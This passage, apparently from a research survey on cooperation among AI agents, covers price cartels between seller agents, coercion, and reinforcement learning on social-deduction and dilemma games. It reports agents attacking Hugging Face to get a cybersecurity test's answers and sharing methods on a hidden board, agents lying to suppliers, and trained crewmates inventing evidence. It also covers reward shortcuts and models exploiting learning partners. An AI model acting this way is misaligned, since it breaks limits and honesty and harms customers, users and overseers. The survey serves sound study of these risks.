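Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that cooperation can harm outsiders, that many of the skills it needs are also useful for coercion, and that cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry. All three problems appear in the pricing game.

The outsiders are the customers. In the example above, they pay 540 more per round at a price of 16 than at the wholesale price, and all of the extra money goes to the sellers. Dafoe and colleagues give other cases, such as bidders who rig an auction, students who share answers in an exam, and criminals who use online reputation systems to trade with strangers. They also cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms might collude without communicating.

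A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers. According to Anderson, the agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so coordination seems to have spread and strengthened misconduct that had begun without it.

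The capabilities that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce others, which means getting something from them through threats or force. An agent that understands what its partner needs also knows where the partner is vulnerable. Learning to send believable messages helps liars as well as honest speakers. A commitment device can back a threat as well as a promise, as when a driver in Chicken locks the steering wheel. In Anthropic's programming conflict, some Mythos agents first overpowered the others and then negotiated with them, so the same agents were good at both coercion and negotiation.

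Punishment holds a price agreement together, because without it a seller has no reason not to undercut its rivals. The agent that warned of a price war was offering to cooperate, but it was also threatening to retaliate if its rivals refused. Useful cooperation often depends on punishment too, such as the penalties in a contract or the retaliation in CoopEval's repeated games. An agent that could never punish anyone would be harmless to its rivals, but it would also struggle to protect a fair agreement.

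Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has probably driven much of the growth of cooperation in biological evolution and human history. Such competition may be a good way to teach agents to cooperate, but they would probably learn coercion too.

### Does wider cooperative skill do more good than harm?

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. Those who cooperate benefit by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that may often be smaller. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up because each agent benefits when its partners get better at cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues also cite the historical shift from tribes to cities and then to states as evidence that large cooperative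 groups tend to do better than small parasitic ones.

The hypothesis depends heavily on its "widely shared" condition. In the pricing game, only the sellers had agents that could talk and plan. Customers with their own agents might form a buying group and refuse to pay more than 12, which would recover most of their loss. Until customers have such agents, better cooperation among sellers can leave customers worse off.

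The programming conflict also shows that agents with equal coercive skill can cancel out each other's efforts and waste a lot of time. The three copies were equally capable, and in the unsettled episodes they fought for four hours without a winner. In other episodes, one copy defeated the other two despite their equal skill.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring tools that help cooperation more than coercion. An agent can ignore cheap talk that doesn't benefit it, and a contract needs everyone's consent, unlike a one-sided threat. These safeguards protect the people who take part in the conversation or sign the contract, but not the customers of a cartel, whose members have all agreed to it. Dafoe and colleagues note that productive societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, but they leave open when such restrictions do more good than harm.

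### Do the models lack ability or inclination?

Anthropic's conclusion that its models lack the disposition to act on what they know is about the hidden-profile and scout tests, and it fits the other experiments less well. Anthropic attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to an "inability to consider the goals of others", which would be a missing capability. Telling the agents at the start that others may have different orders would help test this. If Opus 4.6 then made peace, it would already have had the ability but failed to use it.

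The sellers, by contrast, thought about each other's incentives in the first round without being prompted, and used what they understood to raise prices. They may have lacked a disposition to consider their customers, but their instruction to maximise profit gave them little reason to do so.

Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less than earlier models. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares two later models. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, in one case by making up the prices a previous distributor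 had charged.

Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, which did not collude either, so the two sets of games are not perfectly comparable. But it thought of colluding and decided against it, which points to a change in the model. This supports Anthropic's view that good conduct among agents doesn't follow automatically from greater intelligence. It also suggests that a developer can change a model's disposition without adding a court or regulator to the market where it works.

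Anthropic calls for both environments that put agents under the sort of social pressure that shaped human behaviour and social systems designed for agents that can copy and improve themselves. Besides lacking a stable reputation, agents have less reason than people to talk before they act. People hold long meetings before they start work because talking takes less effort than doing the wrong thing, but an agent needs about as much effort to explain a task to another agent as to do it.

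CoopEval's contracts greatly raised cooperation without changing the models, which supports the case for better institutions. But an institution that exists only in the agents' instructions may achieve little. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had to take assignments from an agent called the CEO. The arrangement made little difference, and all the games were bad. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes the CEO's failure to its lack of real authority, since it could not cancel work or control a budget.

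A limit that agents can't override would work whatever their disposition. In an experiment with a shared system of limited capacity, agents that could not talk to each other flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. A cap on how often each agent could submit requests would have prevented this.

Social pressure can also lead agents to do harm. The threat of a price war, for example, helps keep a cartel together, and the example of its peers encouraged an OpenAI agent to continue an attack. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* raises the question of whether strangers could trick agents that have learned to collaborate into working against their own users. To discourage such behavior, an environment would have to include the people who stand to lose from it, such as customers who can buy elsewhere and users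 who can check whether an agent has bargained away their instructions.

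## Training language models on such tasks

Researchers mostly use cooperative tasks to evaluate models that have already been trained. They can also train models on these tasks, using a program's score for each episode to reinforce the choices that led to high scores.

### From a game to a training signal

In reinforcement learning on an interactive task, a language model plays many episodes, reading descriptions of the situation and replying with messages or actions. A program computes the reward from what happened, for example by checking who won. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that what it wrote in successful episodes becomes more likely and what it wrote in unsuccessful ones less likely. The adjusted model plays the next batch of episodes.

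Many algorithms judge success by comparing episodes that began in the same way. Suppose a player earns 8, 4, 4 and 0 points in four games with the same starting position. The advantage of each game is its score minus the average of the other three, which gives 5.3, 0, 0 and −5.3. In the simplest version, the algorithm reinforces everything the player wrote in the first game, including remarks that had no effect on the result. Models therefore learn slowly from long games with many players.

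When a model's partner is also learning, the payoff from each of the model's actions changes during training. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players might get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the partner cooperates 80% of the time whatever the model does, cooperating earns the model an average of 2.4 points per round and defecting earns 4.2, so the update makes the model defect more often. But the partner is learning from the same games and also starts to defect more, so defecting no longer earns 4.2 points in the next batch. It still earns more than cooperating, so both players drift towards 1 point per round. Ordinary algorithms don't account for this decline because they treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

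### Reading other drivers' intentions

In *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026), a language model drives a car among road users whose intentions it has to infer. Every half-second of simulated time, it reads a description of everyone's position, speed and recent movements, then decides whether to proceed, yield or stop. At a junction, the other driver may insist on going first or be willing to give way. A pedestrian may cross the road or only step towards it. When the model's car is joining from a slip road, a car in the main lane may or may not make room. The simulator sets the intention at the start of each episode and keeps it hidden from the model.

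The reward depends on the simulator's record of what happened. Reaching the goal safely earns about 1, a collision brings a penalty of 1, and partial progress falls in between. A separate measure compares the model's manoeuvres with the other party's true intention. An early version also gave a bonus for explanations that contained words such as "safe" and "yield", but Kumar removed it because a model could earn the bonus without driving better. Automatic tests check that a scripted expert, which reacts to the other party's behaviour, beats drivers that always proceed or always stop.

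Kumar tested six models for 200 episodes per scenario. The table shows how often each reached its goal.

| Driver | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% | 47% |
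| Always proceeds | 49% | 61% | 64% | 58% |
| Scripted expert | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kumar elsewhere gives the expert's success rate at the junction as 89%, so the best models may already match the expert there. But three of the six models did worse on average than a driver that always proceeds. DeepSeek usually failed in the pedestrian scenario because it hesitated until time ran out. Mistral Small chose the right manoeuvre at the junction 92% of the time but reached its goal in only 58% of episodes, so it often failed to carry out a correct decision.

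The junction became harder when a determined driver bluffed by braking at first and then driving on as soon as the model moved. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60%. Gemini's stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited until the other car had stopped. Adding random errors to the reported speeds did not make the junction harder, because models could average them out over several turns.

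Kumar did not train a model on these tasks and warns that the reward is not ready for training, which may expose weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. The merge task has an obvious weakness, because a model that succeeds half the time could reach 64% by learning to proceed every time, without reading anyone's intentions. Most of that gain would disappear if the other car more often refused to give way.

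Experiments with written stories show that such shortcuts can greatly raise a model's score on one kind of question without improving its performance on related ones. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, rewarded the model Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers about what characters believe. Training on one set of conversations raised its accuracy on new questions of the same kind from 27% to 91.5%. When asked to list everyone in such a conversation who knew a certain fact, the model scored 41%, compared with 43% before training. On stories from a source not used in training, seven differently trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, while the untrained model scored 59%.

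After training, the model also did better on questions that should have been harder than on easier ones. Before training, it correctly answered 66% of questions with one layer, which ask what one character believes, and 34% of those with four layers, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan believes. After training on questions with up to three layers, it scored 73% on one layer and 94% on four. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had probably learned patterns in the templates that generated the stories. Training only on four-layer questions lowered accuracy on one-layer questions to 35%.

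In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) had models write short if-then rules connecting what a character perceives to what the character will do. Reinforcement learning with these rules beat prompting and supervised training on four benchmarks. Rules written by the larger models also helped GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained with them. The rules therefore capture more than the quirks of the model that wrote them, although they might still describe a pattern specific to the benchmark.

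### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates and an imposter move between rooms on a small grid. The crewmates carry out tasks while the imposter tries to kill them unseen. When a player reports a body, each player speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter.

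Winning says little about the quality of any one message. A crewmate may argue well and still lose, or vote for an innocent player and win because the others voted correctly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals. Between messages, the program asks every crewmate whom it would vote for at that moment. To teach listening, the algorithm raises the probability that the model assigns to the real imposter, whose identity the program knows. To teach speaking, it rewards the crewmate that has just spoken by

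*B*<sub>after</sub> − *B*<sub>before</sub>

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real imposter. Suppose a witness is 90% sure that Green is the killer and two other crewmates are 30% sure, so *B* is 1.5. If the witness's message raises the others to 60% and 70%, *B* becomes 2.2 and the witness earns 0.7.

The untrained model, which was small even for 2025, won fewer than 20% of its games. Training it only to win raised its win rate considerably, and adding both signals doubled the resulting rate. Most of that second gain came from training the model to listen. Once crewmates could interpret messages, they shared their suspicions usefully even without a reward for speaking, and adding that reward helped relatively little. But a model that could identify imposters at the start soon lost that ability when trained only to win. The Speaker-Listener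 task has a similar problem, since the speaker cannot learn what to say while the listener ignores its messages.

The advantage persisted when the researchers changed the layout, the number of tasks and the number of players, although training had always used five players. It also persisted against imposters that trained against the crewmates and learned to accuse their accusers. After a few rounds of this training, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The main experiments did not include people or a different game.

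However, the crewmates became less honest with training and sometimes invented evidence against the imposter. The speaking reward measures only whether others move towards the right answer, so a made-up sighting of the real imposter is rewarded as much as a true one. The program records what each player saw, so a designer could deduct points for claims that contradict the record.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, confirmed that training on wins and losses alone is unreliable. They trained models on six hidden-role games with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end of the game by naming the player who is Merlin. The model improved steadily in this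 role while saying less and less, often only agreeing with others until its final guess. Its reward depended largely on one inference, so it could learn to make that inference from wins and losses.

Rewarding models directly for correct inferences worked more widely. Qwen2.5-7B, which Sarangi and Salam also used, improved from 55% to 78% at identifying each Avalon player's side. Its inferences improved most late in the game, when more votes and missions were on record.

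Zhang and colleagues also rewarded influence without requiring honesty. In one experiment, the model played a character who protects the werewolf by turning suspicion on someone innocent. Training raised the share of other players' votes that went to its chosen victim by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Influence can also hurt honest players, because a villager who persuades others to suspect the wrong person helps the werewolves. When the researchers told an untrained Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others, its win rate as a villager fell from 21% to 12%. The rate rose to 34% when they also told it to track who was probably a werewolf.

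### Ordinary training makes models greedier

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with copies of themselves in three social dilemmas. The models moved towards defection, as the arithmetic predicts. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, every model's score started above 1 point per round and fell towards 1.

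Their Trust-and-Split game adds conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins after privately drawing rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. It then reveals both hands and both requests.

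| | Winning hand | Losing hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player with the losing hand asks for nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both players ask for all ten coins | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |

The player with the losing hand gains 5 points by being greedy but lowers its partner's score by 50. Holding back is worthwhile only if the partner will do the same when the hands are reversed. After ordinary training, the models averaged 27.5 points. They told each other their hands honestly, but the messages no longer affected what they did, and both asked for everything.

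Training each model on the total of both players' rewards produced near-perfect cooperation, at 49.9 points each. But these models had learned to give way to anyone. Against greedy partners, they averaged 17.5 points while their partners got 50.6.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which assumes that a partner tends to choose whatever pays it best. A model can therefore influence its partner by making good treatment profitable. In simplified form, the method gives each action a credit of

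*A*<sub>1</sub> + β · *S* · *A*<sub>2</sub>

where *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the action's advantages for the model and for its partner, *S* is the sum of the model's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting most, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose β is 1, and giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the model and 2 for its partner. If the model has recently done well, with *S* at 1, the credit is −1 + 2 = 1, and training encourages the concession. If it has done badly, with *S* at −1, the credit is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. Over many games, the model learns to return good treatment and withhold concessions after bad treatment.

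The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "cooperative" models were trained on the total reward, the "greedy" models on their own reward, and the "reciprocal" models with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
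| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The reciprocal models conceded little to greedy partners but took some advantage of unconditionally cooperative ones. With each other, they averaged 41.6 out of a maximum of 50. This average includes two of the eight training runs that ended in greedy play, so the six successful runs must have averaged about 46.

Piche and colleagues then fixed one player's policy and trained a new, selfish model against it. When the fixed player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new model began to exploit it after about 50 updates. The new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. When the fixed player was a reciprocal model, the new model learned to cooperate. Fixing the policy worked much like a commitment device, because a partner could learn by trial that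 greed would always bring retaliation, which a model that was still learning could not guarantee.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two richer games. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 updates and the model's output became malformed. The method also requires the partner's rewards during training, which the owner of a rival agent may not disclose.

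A model that anticipates how its partner learns can also exploit that partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of a small Gemma model. One was updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, was updated only after five episodes, so its total reward reflected how its behaviour had changed its partner.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
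|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. The partner ended up worse off than if both had always defected. In the Stag Hunt, the shaper did best if both hunted stag, and it led its partner to do so. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. Its partner, whose payoffs stayed the same, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86.

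The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, but giving an ordinary learner similar information did not produce the same effect. The players could only choose between two actions and could not talk, so the results may not carry over to agents that negotiate. Still, the results suggest a danger for any deployed model that keeps learning from its dealings with others, since a patient partner could train it to accept bad terms.

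### Earning the reward without the skill

Agents that train together can raise their reward through private conventions, as self-play agents do in Hanabi. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes stopped speaking in discussions and voted for whoever spoke, since only the imposter still did. In other runs they all stayed in the starting room, where they could witness any murder or vote out anyone who left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but would fail if the imposter knew them or if one of the crewmates didn't. The researchers prevented them by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that no convention could rely on every crewmate adopting it.

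A model's language can drift during training, so Sarkar and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from the word choices it had made before training. When they set the penalty too low, discussions turned into random text within a few rounds of training. The model also began to insert game commands into its speech, because training had made those commands more likely everywhere. Training it to predict its next observation as well as choose actions largely stopped this. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids an unreadable code by having a language model write the rules for messages as a computer program, though the agents that send the messages are small networks.

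A model can also adapt too closely to one partner. Piche and colleagues had their reciprocal models play half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. This mattered most in a game about dividing hats, books and balls, where both players can see what each item is worth to the other. Models that trained with earlier versions averaged 111 points, while those that trained only with the current version averaged 83, about the same as greedy players. Models that trained with earlier versions but without the Advantage Alignment term still became greedy in all three games. Earlier versions of one model also vary less than unfamiliar partners do.

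When β is large, the Advantage Alignment formula can reward a model for doing badly itself and then harming its partner, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues saw models move in this direction and chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greed.

### New opponents, people and other games

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how a trained model performs against unfamiliar opponents. They trained a model to control all the villagers in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding it for identifying roles and influencing votes. Its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training. The model then played 100 games against each of nine other models, which controlled the wolves. Its win rate in these games ranged from 72% against Kimi K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

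The opponents were new, but the villagers' teammates were still copies of themselves. All the villagers used one model and all the wolves another, so the villagers might have recognised the wolves partly by their writing style. If so, the clue was imperfect, because the villagers were far from identifying every role. Replacing one villager with an untrained model would show how much the team depended on familiar teammates, as the fixed crewmate did in Sarkar and colleagues' study.

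No people played in these games, but raters compared complete game records from before and after training without knowing which was which. The average rating for overall quality rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5, and the trained model did better in 42 of 74 matched pairs and worse in seven. Ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which may have been chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people, but they also check whether the results depend on games where the "scalable evaluator" overlapped with an opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus. A language model may therefore have supplied many of the ratings.

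Sivakumaran and colleagues' training in Overcooked gives better evidence about new partners, because its gains carried over to games with GPT-5.4.

There is less evidence that skills carry over to other games. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, trained one model separately on 15 roles from nine games and tested each version on every role. They used supervised training on records of successful games instead of reinforcement learning. A version trained to pick out a grid from its description scored 0.44 at giving clues in the word game Codenames, while the version trained to give those clues scored only 0.27. They set aside about 20 test games per role, so some of the differences between versions are probably noise.

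Transfer often worked in only one direction. Training on a text adventure left the model at least as good as before at both roles in Codenames, but training on any of the other 14 roles made it worse at the adventure. Most of the experiments on hidden roles and social dilemmas would miss such losses because they test models only on the game they trained on. Momentè and colleagues also found almost no connection between how similarly two games changed the model's weights and whether training on one helped with the other, so finding out reliably whether a skill carries over requires having the model play the other game.
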